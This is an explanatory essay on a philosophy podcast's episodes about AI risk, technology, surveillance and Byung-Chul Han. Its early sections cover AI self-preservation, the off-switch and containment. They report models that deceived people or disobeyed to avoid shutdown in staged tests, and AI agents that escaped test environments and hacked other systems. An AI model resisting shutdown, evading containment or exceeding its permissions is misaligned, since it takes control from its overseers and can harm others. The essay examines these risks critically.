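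The worried side replies with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with certain things, such as energy and resources, and impossible to achieve if you no longer exist. West quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a person baking a cheesecake and a person flying to Australia both benefit from "not dying in the next five minutes". A machine could therefore try to survive without any instinct to do so. West aptly compares this with the difference between Schopenhauer, who thought the will to live was basic, and Nietzsche, who considered self-preservation a by-product of another drive.

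West's worried speaker says we know this because "we've run the experiments to test it out". In August 2023 that was mostly untrue. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea and named it in 2012. Both reasoned from what planning requires rather than from experiments. The closest thing to an experiment was a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which language models trained on human feedback more often gave answers expressing a wish not to be shut down. The study did not test whether they would resist. Since then, researchers have seen some models deceive people or disobey instructions in order to avoid shutdown in staged tests, though they disagree about what this implies for ordinary use.

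The theory also applies to fewer systems than West suggests. A system has this reason to survive only if it plans ahead and understands that someone could switch it off. A chess program models only the board, and a machine whose only task ends at noon has no reason to keep running afterwards.

The sceptic concedes the point about survival but questions whether a superintelligence would be hostile. Deer are more intelligent than spiders, the sceptic argues, yet campers don't worry about deer, so why shouldn't a superintelligence be compassionate? The worried speaker grants that it might be, but borrows Harris's reply that this is a "strange thing to be confident about". That is a good answer to anyone who is sure that all will go well, but it applies equally to Harris, who said in 2016 that he found it very hard to see how AI "won't destroy us".

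### Giving a machine the right goal

West describes the alignment problem as making a superintelligence's values match ours and keeping them matched as ours change. Philosophers have argued about ethics for thousands of years without agreeing on a list of values to program in. Even if they did agree, Yudkowsky says, the problem would remain, because we can train a system to show certain outward behaviour but don't know how to give it particular inner goals.

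West uses Bostrom's paperclip maximiser to illustrate the problem. People who want to be cautious give an AGI the seemingly harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It gets better at the job, mines the whole planet and finally uses human bodies as a source of carbon. In West's other example, a machine has orders to eliminate cancer without killing anyone. It keeps people's heads alive in jars, since most cancers occur in the rest of the body.

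In both stories, people ask for the wrong thing and the machine does it. The problem Yudkowsky raises would remain even if they asked for the right thing, because good behaviour in training might come from some other goal that happened to produce it. The literal-minded genie of the stories is a less convincing picture of language models, since ChatGPT could have told its users in 2023 that they didn't want their heads in jars. But a system can identify what people want without having it as a goal, which West's examples don't show.

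### Switching it off and locking it in

The sceptic now suggests that alignment needn't be perfect as long as we can switch the machine off. West replies, with a comparison he credits to Russell, that this is like playing chess against a far better player and planning to checkmate them as soon as you start losing. If you could beat the machine whenever you liked, you wouldn't need its help.

The chess comparison assumes that the contest is already equal. In chess both sides start with the same pieces, but a company that owns the building, the chips and the power supply an AI depends on starts with nearly all the advantages. The analogy fits a later stage, when the AI runs in many places or people depend on it too much to turn it off.

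Russell also has a constructive answer that West leaves out, although the reading list for the episode *Is Artificial Intelligence really an existential threat?* includes the book that contains it, *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people value. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 2 units on average (6 minus 4). If the machine lets a well-informed person switch it off whenever the plan would do harm, the average rises to 6, because only the good outcomes remain. The machine therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch working. This advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain of its own judgement, or if the person with the switch judges badly. Even so, the proposal is a direct reply to the argument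 about survival, and leaving it out makes the dialogue one-sided.

The sceptic's last suggestion is to contain the AGI. West objects that software has bugs and that a superintelligence might talk someone into releasing it. He asks the listener to imagine a prison whose warden and guards are all five years old and about to burn the place down. A responsible adult locked inside would persuade one of them to open the door and then help, rather than stay behind bars and patiently teach them to read. So even a system with good intentions might not stay where we put it.

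West credits this image to Russell, but it appears to be the physicist Max Tegmark's. SuperSummary's guide to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) quotes a scenario in which a disease has killed everyone over five except you, and a group of kindergartners lock you in a cell and tell you to help humanity flourish. Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?* reproduces a version by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, in which blind five-year-olds built the prison. West's reading list includes both *Life 3.0* and Russell's book, so he may have confused the two.

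West says companies already keep their systems in a "black box" for this reason, but he confuses secrecy with containment. OpenAI hid how GPT-4 worked but let anyone with an account talk to it.

The sceptic's best argument, which comes after the dialogue has ended, is that if mere possibility is reason enough to worry, we should worry about everything, including human-animal hybrids taking over the planet. West guesses that Harris would say we should be concerned about all such technologies, and recalls that Harris warned in 2015 of a pandemic. But one good warning doesn't help us divide limited attention between dangers. For that we need some idea of how likely each one is, which the episode doesn't give.

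### Technology is not neutral

West opens #184 by asking whether technology is only a tool, good or bad depending on who uses it. Near the end he says that "technology is not a neutral thing". He doesn't attribute this claim to anyone, and it answers his opening question, so it is probably his own view. He supports it with Michel Foucault's advice to distrust any power that claims to be neutral, and with the idea of affordances, the things a new technology allows people to do. He adds that new technology also takes away things people could do before.

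In a later episode, West credits the French thinker Bruno Latour with the claim that a technology carries "a kind of latent morality". Latour himself locates the moral difference in the combination of person and technology. In his best-known example, a person with a gun is a different agent from the same person without one, and the gun is also different in someone's hand. Nor does what a technology lets people do show that it has a morality of its own, since the same physics gives us bombs and cancer treatment. But West's argument doesn't depend on technology having a morality. If an invention lets people do something catastrophic, that is reason enough to examine it before anyone misuses it.

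Normally a company releases a product, the public tries it, and the government writes rules once the harm is visible. West accepts this for blenders, but his main conclusion is that it is too risky for AGI or engineered viruses, because the first accident could be too large to learn from. He thinks the discussion is useful even if AGI never arrives, because an algorithm can have the wrong goal without being superintelligent. For example, a social media algorithm designed to maximise engagement will fill a feed with misinformation and political anger if those hold people's attention.

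### A barrier before release

West asks whether new technologies need something like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. He also asks whether government should do the job, and how to do it without stifling innovation. He leaves his listeners to answer all three questions.

Governments had built parts of such a barrier by December 2026. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers do not include a rule like the FDA's, which requires approval before sale.

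In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Congress is considering three major proposals and has passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which comes closest to what West had in mind.

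A barrier at release would still miss some of the danger he describes, because an AI agent, unlike a drug, can leave the laboratory by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations.

### Whether anyone can stop

West ends #184 by considering the obvious alternative, a ban, but says "we can't stop at this point". Harris had likewise said in 2016 that there was "no brake to pull". West argues that AGI is unlike a nuclear reactor because graphics chips are everywhere, the algorithms are publicly known, and anyone with enough insight and free time could work out how to build it, for an enormous reward.

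The economics of 2026 don't support this picture. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). Spending on that scale is hard to hide from a regulator. The June withdrawal also shows that a government can stop particular models, at least for a while.

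Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give West's claim more support. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it. But the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was made by a Chinese company, not a hobbyist. So a halt would be difficult mainly because companies and countries would have to agree to it. Governments have sometimes reached such agreements on other weapons and technologies.

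### The peasant's novel

Episode #185 followed on 10 August 2023 and turned to generative AI, which produces text and images. According to the summary on Philosophize This!, it begins with a peasant farmer reading a science-fiction novel about machines transforming human life, which turns out to describe the Industrial Revolution. The thought experiment counters the feeling that drastic change is impossible well, but it is a weaker reason to expect any particular change, because the farmer could just as easily have read a novel about cities on the moon.

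The episode follows AI from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Social media companies had mainly used AI to rank what other people made, but the new models could make things themselves. Optimists hope this will spread expertise in medicine and education and make everyone more productive. Critics fear manipulation, lost jobs and unstable democracies. In the episodes that follow, West discusses another possible outcome, a digital panopticon.

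He draws on Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris (no relation to Sam), who founded the Center for Humane Technology, and on the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harris and Raskin campaigned about social media before they turned to AI. Harris told The Great Simplification (2026) that this shift began in January 2023, when people inside AI laboratories called them both. Later that year, they and Harari wrote a New York Times article calling on world leaders to act, which the pair's podcast, Your Undivided Attention, recommends. Harari is especially concerned with culture. In a 2024 conversation with Raskin, published by the Center for Humane Technology as *Yuval Noah Harari*, he asks whether history will still be the story of people once AI can produce the works that shape it.

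These worries don't depend on AGI or on a machine with its own goals, so someone who rejects all of Sam Harris's premises can still share them. The summary also says that awareness and education still offer people a choice. That is hard to reconcile with the ending of #184, a week earlier, where the race was described as already unstoppable.

### Frankenstein and the duties of a creator

West returned to the subject in *Episode 238* of *Philosophize This!*, on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). The episode list in canoncannon's *Philosophize This!* dates the episode to 8 October 2025. Victor Frankenstein secretly builds his creature in his apartment, is disgusted when it comes to life, and runs away. The creature is gentle at first. It eats no meat and gathers firewood for a poor family, and it turns to murder only after people attack it for its looks and its maker refuses to care for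 it. West concludes from the story that inventors need ethics and a community to restrain them, and that creators remain responsible for what they make.

West applies the first lesson to AI in his own voice. He says AI companies shut themselves away, avoid transparency and have everyone sign confidentiality agreements, while aiming to create a new species that could endanger everybody else. He warns that "we may be creating a monster" in the same way Victor did. The comparison fits the companies' secrecy about research but fits their products less well, since Victor hid his creature from the world and AI companies compete to put theirs in front of as many people as possible.

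West also retells a scene that suits the control problem better, though he doesn't make the connection. The creature promises to disappear into South America if Victor makes it a companion. Victor agrees, but then realises that he cannot enforce the promise and that two creatures could breed, so he tears up his work. He stops because he cannot be sure how his creation will behave once it is free.

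West applies the second lesson to technology in general, and to parents and societies that reject people. He never asks whether an AI system might deserve care, although he had devoted several episodes to which beings are conscious. The creature is also a poor model for the danger described in #184, because it kills out of loneliness and resentment, the same human motives the sceptic accused worried people of projecting onto machines.

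## Technology as control: Heidegger, Foucault and Byung-Chul Han

West has also made a group of episodes about technology that controls people while working as its makers intended, unlike Frankenstein's creature and the superintelligence of #184, which are frightening because they escape control. The thinkers he draws on disagree about who holds the power. Martin Heidegger thinks nobody in particular does. Michel Foucault finds it in institutions such as schools and hospitals, and Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who writes in German, thinks people increasingly control themselves.

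### Heidegger's forest

West covered Heidegger's view of technology in *Episode #101* (2017). Heidegger starts from the ordinary definition of technology as a means to an end, which he considers correct but incomplete. Making something also brings out a possibility that was already there, as a carver brings a rolling pin out of a tree, and Heidegger calls this revealing. Older crafts did it by working with a material, whereas with modern technology people demand that nature supply energy and materials they can extract and store.

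Heidegger's term "enframing" means the modern way of seeing everything only as supply, or "standing-reserve". In West's telling, a peasant may keep a pile of spare logs but still sees them as pieces of a tree that will warm his house. A furniture company sees the same trees only as supply, and asks whether it can get 612 coffee tables out of them instead of 588. The difference is in how each sees the trees, not in how much damage each does. Peasants with axes cleared much of Europe's forest, so West's respectful peasant is doubtful as history, though he does illustrate the distinction.

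West wonders whether companies might come to see people as supply too and doubts that Heidegger explicitly predicted it, but Heidegger described it as already happening. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he writes about a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now serves an industry that needs cellulose for paper and paper for magazines. He also mentions the phrase "human resources". The podcast's own summary, *Heidegger Pt. 2*, describes this correctly.

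West also makes enframing sound like an attitude that people have adopted. Heidegger calls modern technology "no merely human doing", and his essay describes enframing as "nothing technological". For him, it is the way things appear to people in a given age, before anyone chooses an attitude to them. West treats modern technology as a by-product of science, while Heidegger argued nearly the reverse. He accepted that modern physics came before modern technology, but argued that physics already treated nature as something to calculate and put to use.

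Heidegger thinks a company can't escape enframing by resolving to respect trees, because enframing isn't an attitude and such a resolution comes too late. He thinks a plan to manage technology better would be more enframing. He hopes instead for a "free relationship" to technology, in which people keep using it but notice that usefulness is only one of the ways things can matter.

For the opposing view, West turns to the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw science and technology as liberation. West supports this view with his grandmother's frostbite and the fall in infant mortality that technology brought. He replies on Heidegger's behalf that we also lost part of what it means to be human. West doesn't explain how to judge whether that loss was too great, and Heidegger makes this difficult because he distrusts the calculating habit of weighing losses against gains.

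### Letting be, and what it implies for AI

By *Episode 215*, released in October 2024, West has extended the idea to people. He describes a world in which "every thing and every one" is an object to manipulate and optimise. Heidegger's later answer was "releasement" or "letting-be", a kind of thinking that doesn't try to impose the will on things. West explores this answer through the philosopher Simon Critchley's book on mysticism.

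His best example is a hiker who reaches a clearing and feels overwhelmed by the view. She at once explains the feeling away by telling herself that she only slept six hours, that curiosity is a survival mechanism, and that a strict stepfather taught her humility. She is managing her own experience the way the furniture company manages timber. But someone can know why a view moves her and still be moved. Critchley suggests music, poetry and slow reading as ways into such experiences. West himself believes that Critchley's book could begin a shift of this kind.

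The philosopher Iain Thomson (2025) applies enframing to AI in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, which neither episode does. He thinks our anxiety about new technology gives us something important to think about, which we can recognise only if we step back, at least briefly, from the demand to stop or control it at once. His interview with Ethics Circle covers the possibility that AI is dangerous because people stop thinking, rather than because it is too clever. He also discusses the danger that people lower their standards and mistake a supplement for the real thing.

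On this view, solving the alignment problem would not be enough, because an obedient AI could still do harm if people came to see friendship or learning as an output for it to optimise. West reaches a similar conclusion in 2025, though through Han rather than Heidegger. The argument is less useful to a regulator who must decide this week whether a company can release a model, since stepping back to think can't replace that decision.

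### The panopticon and the freedom quotient

In episode #186, released on 24 August 2023, West turns to surveillance. EBSCO's *Panopticon* describes the round prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 1780s, with cells along the wall and a guard tower in the centre. Prisoners can't tell whether the guard is looking, so they police themselves even if the tower is empty. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault argued that schools, factories, hospitals and barracks work similarly. A pupil who may face inspection at any moment learns to inspect himself, using standards of normality that other people have set.

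Philosophize This! calls the modern version a digital panopticon that we may not realise we live in. But Bentham's design works only on prisoners who know about the tower. A shopper who doesn't know that a website is timing how long she looks at a pair of shoes has no reason to behave differently. The comparison fits someone who avoids posting a joke online because an employer might read it, but hidden tracking must affect people in some other way.

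West draws on the work of the British philosopher Stephen Cave. According to *Are we heading for a digital prison?*, Cave points out that people have long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling others, including in colonialism and eugenics. He proposes measuring free will with a "freedom quotient", modelled on IQ, which combines three abilities: thinking of options, choosing between them, and carrying out the choice.

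An algorithm could weaken all three abilities in a single evening. Suppose a woman wants to watch something for an hour and then practise the guitar. The app shows her only programmes like those she has already seen, which narrows her options. It ranks first whatever is most likely to keep her watching, which distorts her judgement of what is worth seeing. When the hour ends, the next episode starts automatically, and she keeps watching instead of practising. Software can also strengthen each ability. A search engine can suggest options, a comparison site can help her weigh them, and a timer can help her stop.

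A single score would hide what is wrong. Someone who scores 90 for options, 90 for choosing and 0 for carrying out the choice would average 60, despite being unable to act on any decision. The three parts are more useful as a checklist for judging software than as a quotient.

### The case for watching everyone

West opens *Episode #187* with the benefits of total surveillance that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes in an article. If cameras recorded everything, almost nobody would plan a crime. Bribery, police brutality and domestic abuse would leave evidence. Countries could keep smaller armies because nobody could prepare a secret attack, and health officials could trace an epidemic quickly. Governments could permit dangerous research and watch for the few people likely to misuse it. Passwords and queues would disappear.

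Several of these benefits depend on who can see the recordings. If only the government can, nothing stops the police from deleting footage of a beating. If everyone can, the police have to behave, but so does everybody else, and West's creepy neighbour can ask about the two spoons of sugar you put on your cornflakes. West doesn't separate these two arrangements, so he weighs the benefits of one against the drawbacks of the other. Near-perfect enforcement also does harm when the law is unjust. England treated sex between men as a crime until 1967, and a state with Armstrong's cameras could have caught nearly everyone who broke that law.

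West then describes a choice between two schools, which he remembers from a philosopher he doesn't name. It appears to be Emrys Westacott's comparison of "Scrutiny College" and "Probity College" in the magazine *Philosophy Now* (2010). One school has cameras and microphones on every desk, and no cheating. The other trusts its students and punishes those it catches. West asks which you would rather attend, and why. The example shows that we care about more than the amount of cheating, perhaps because we want people to be honest for their own reasons. But a student who loses a scholarship to a cheat might prefer the cameras, and people can't choose a country as easily as a school.

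### Whether privacy is a right of its own

A more basic challenge comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that every violation of privacy also violates some other right. Reading someone's diary violates their property rights, and eavesdropping, West suggests, may be trespass or interference with bodily autonomy. West presents this as an argument that privacy may be a false category, which slightly overstates Thomson's view. She accepted that people have a right to privacy, but thought it was a cluster of rights that we could explain without referring to privacy.

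Thomson's view has an awkward result for the digital cases. Suppose a shop works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The shop owns its sales records, and it hasn't entered her house or touched her diary. Thomson held that nobody has a right that a fact about them remain unknown, so on her account the inference itself wrongs no one. Anyone who thinks the inference wrongs the customer needs a right to privacy that the older rights don't cover.

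West combines several later writers' replies to Thomson. Privacy gives people room to read and discuss half-formed ideas. It lets them decide who comes close, which matters greatly to an adult who has escaped abusive parents. It also protects the eccentricity that John Stuart Mill thought a society needs to avoid stagnation. These are good reasons to value privacy, but they don't quite answer Thomson, because something can be very valuable without being a separate right.

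West also reports a feminist objection that men have used privacy to hide what they do to women at home. Another theory treats privacy as part of liberty. He offers the reply that free speech and freedom of religion are liberties that have nothing to do with privacy. That shows only that liberty includes more than privacy, which is consistent with the theory.

### Emergencies that don't end

Privacy may instead be an interest to weigh against others, such as public health. West says Covid forced everyone to show where they stood on this. His security-minded speaker follows Thomas Hobbes, who thought people give up freedom to a government in return for safety. The speaker adds that because of bioweapons and AI, people must now give up more. The freedom-minded speaker replies that governments almost never return such rights without a bloody revolution.

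The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben offers a theory for this fear. In a "state of exception", a government takes emergency powers, ordinary life stops, and measures that people accepted for the crisis outlast it. West repeats two of Agamben's examples, barbed wire from the First World War and nuclear power from the Second. The first is wrong as West tells it, because American ranchers had fenced the plains with barbed wire decades before 1914.

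The claim is also too sweeping. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, and the US Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, both without a revolution. The worry is still reasonable, because much of the surveillance introduced after the attacks of September 2001 survived. West also omits that Agamben wrote in February 2020 that Italy's emergency measures were unfounded, weeks before the coronavirus overwhelmed hospitals in the north.

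### Deleuze and the business of data

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze explains how surveillance can work on people who don't notice it. In a short 1990 essay, he argued that Foucault's separate institutions were giving way to a "society of control". Factory workers used to leave one role when they left work and take up another at home. Now the boss calls at ten at night and a mother texts during a meeting, so people never fully leave any role. Learning never ends either, and companies keep changing their bonuses and incentives, whereas factories kept a fixed routine.

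This kind of control works even on people who haven't absorbed a rule. Deleuze says it deals with "dividuals", pieces of a person that a computer can measure. Amazon treats you as a set of shopping tendencies, and a website can show you soap based only on the fact that you are reading about stains. In an example West leaves out, Deleuze describes a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card. A computer may refuse the card on a particular day, which controls residents whether or not they feel watched. West says the theory is useful even if it turns out to be metaphorical or speculative.

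West is less careful with a definition from the sociologist David Lyon, who counts attention to people's personal details as surveillance when it is systematic and aims to influence, manage or control them. West applies this to watching other people play video games, but even a nosy viewer isn't managing anyone. The definition is a much better fit for the company that records what the viewer watches.

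That company is the subject of Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which comes first on the reading list on the page for #187, *How much freedom would you trade for security?* West never mentions her or surveillance capitalism in the episode. Zuboff argues that firms collect far more behavioural data than they need to provide a service, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions. Without this argument, West can describe the soap advertisement but can't explain why anyone built the system behind it. He also treats the matter mainly as a bargain between citizens and governments, although his own example of a bad trade is giving up all your personal information for a roast beef sandwich five minutes sooner.

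Ferriss introduces West as someone who never aims to tell people what to think, and in #187 West says "it's not my job to be political", meaning that listeners should work out for themselves how the debate applies to current issues. But he does take a position, saying that it would be silly either to ban surveillance or to live in Orwell's *1984*, and that surveillance is a powerful tool which, like the police, needs limits. He directs most of his sarcasm at people who give up privacy too easily, as when he mockingly offers to let the medical establishment inspect the inside of his body.

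West also tells listeners that accepting all cookies on a website is a vote, and that informed citizens are the line of defence. But a person who refuses cookies protects only some of her own data and doesn't change the business model, and she can't read the terms of every site she visits. Laws and court cases are more likely to change what companies may collect.

### From "should" to "can"

Han describes a form of control that needs almost no watchman. In #188, West presents Han's claim that an achievement society has replaced the disciplinary one, and that "can" has replaced "should". A factory worker has a foreman who tells him what he should do, and he stops when his shift ends. A freelance designer hears only that she can earn more, look better and sleep more efficiently, so she never knows when she has done enough. She exploits herself and experiences it as freedom. If she fails she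 blames herself, so Han expects depression where earlier critics of capitalism expected revolt.

*Everything that connects us is slowly disappearing*, episode #189, adds that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where a pleasant drug keeps people docile, describes our society better than *1984*. Han also mourns the loss of rituals, which he considers "temporal technologies" because they divide up time. A graduation ceremony marks the end of one part of a student's life, while self-improvement has no such ending. Han's model for resistance is the "idiot", who slows down, tolerates uncertainty and doesn't keep up. Living this way is easier for a well-known philosopher than for someone with two jobs, and companies already sell retreats from technology as another way to improve performance.

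Han's history depends on a contrast with Foucault that scholars have challenged. *Han, lector de Foucault* (2020) argues that Han fails to see that Foucault's biopolitics, the management of a population's life and health, already worked by encouraging people. It also objects that he neglects the importance of perspective in the panopticon and the impossibility of escaping power relations. West makes the first problem worse in Episode 232 by illustrating the older, negative kind of power with a king or queen who tells people what they can't do. But at the start of Episode 187, he had distinguished that kind of power from Foucault's institutions, which shape people without threatening violence.

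### How much evidence Han has

Han's claims about illness need data, but he writes as a cultural critic and offers very little. West reports him as saying that a big change in the late 1980s produced more anxiety and depression. In *Challenging the Myth of an "Epidemic" of Common Mental Disorders* (2014), Amanda Baxter and colleagues found no rise in the worldwide rate of either condition between 1990 and 2010, the year Han published *The Burnout Society*. The number of cases grew because the population grew and aged. Depression among American teenagers has risen sharply since then, but researchers dispute the cause.

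Burnout is even harder to track. In *Prevalence of Burnout Among Physicians* (2018), Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed 182 studies and found at least 142 definitions of burnout, with prevalence estimates from 0 to about 80 per cent.

Research on work also provides some evidence against Han's theory. Töres Theorell and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review Including Meta-Analysis of Work Environment and Depressive Symptoms* (2015), found more depressive symptoms among people whose jobs combine high demands with little control. That seems closer to the foreman's "should" than the designer's "can". Han may still be right about ambitious professionals, but his theory doesn't obviously fit warehouse workers whose scanners time every item they pick.

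West doesn't raise any of this in his two 2025 episodes on Han. In Episode 232 he says that if Han is right, "you'd expect to see" busy people with hazy memories of their own lives, but he doesn't check whether this is so. He opens Episode 235 with the complaint that Han is too negative, and jokes that someone should send Han an edible arrangement. That complaint is about Han's mood and doesn't show that he is wrong.

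### Stories, data and the self as a resource

Episode #232, from July 2025, is about Han's *The Crisis of Narration*. Han borrows a contrast from the critic Walter Benjamin between a fire in a Paris attic, which grips people at once, and a revolution in Madrid, which they can understand only through its history. (West credits the line to Benjamin, who was quoting the founder of the newspaper *Le Figaro*.) A story selects events and connects past, present and future, whereas an Instagram "story" shows one moment and disappears after 24 hours. Similarly, memory keeps what mattered, while a phone's photo archive keeps everything. Han uses the term "story selling" for the way brands and politicians sell substitutes to people who miss real stories.

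West blames technology companies for much of this, saying they want users "stuck in an overly emotional state" because such users are easier to track and exploit. This is the closest he comes to Zuboff's argument. Han may not share this emphasis, since the Han scholars Steven Knepper and Robert Wyllie told Mars Hill Audio (2026) that Han blames human desires rather than the developers of media.

Han's argument about AI responds to a 2008 *Wired* article in which Chris Anderson announced that with enough data nobody would need theories. Han replies that data can show that two things happen together but not what they mean, and that a theory is a kind of story. He thinks AI has *Intelligenz*, the processing of information, but lacks *Geist*, or spirit, which he thinks real storytelling needs. West compares this to Chomsky's argument and describes AI as "glorified auto-complete" that only rearranges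 what people have already said. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that description hard to defend. They don't undermine Han's other reason, that AI has no life for a story to make sense of, because a system could find a new proof without having a life.

Han also predicts that people who rely on AI will lose imagination. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested a similar idea in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). Writers who received ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more alike. AI may therefore help individual writers while making literature as a whole less varied, though one short experiment can't show the effects of relying on it for years.

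In #235, West finally connects Han to Heidegger. He says everything and everyone in the burnout society becomes an object that serves some project, and he identifies this as enframing. The connection is good, and Han wrote his doctorate on Heidegger. It also extends the doubt West had in 2017, because people treat themselves as standing-reserve and track their own sleep and steps as the company tracked its timber.

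Han's alternative comes from Zen Buddhism, which regards the self as a set of relationships rather than a separate thing to build up and sell. West says the burnout society is "uniquely possible" where people hold a traditional Western view of the self. Japan is an awkward case for that claim, because people there have practised Zen for some eight hundred years, yet the word *karoshi*, death from overwork, is Japanese. Han could answer that modern Japan adopted Western capitalism, but then the economy may explain the exhaustion better than any philosophy of the self.
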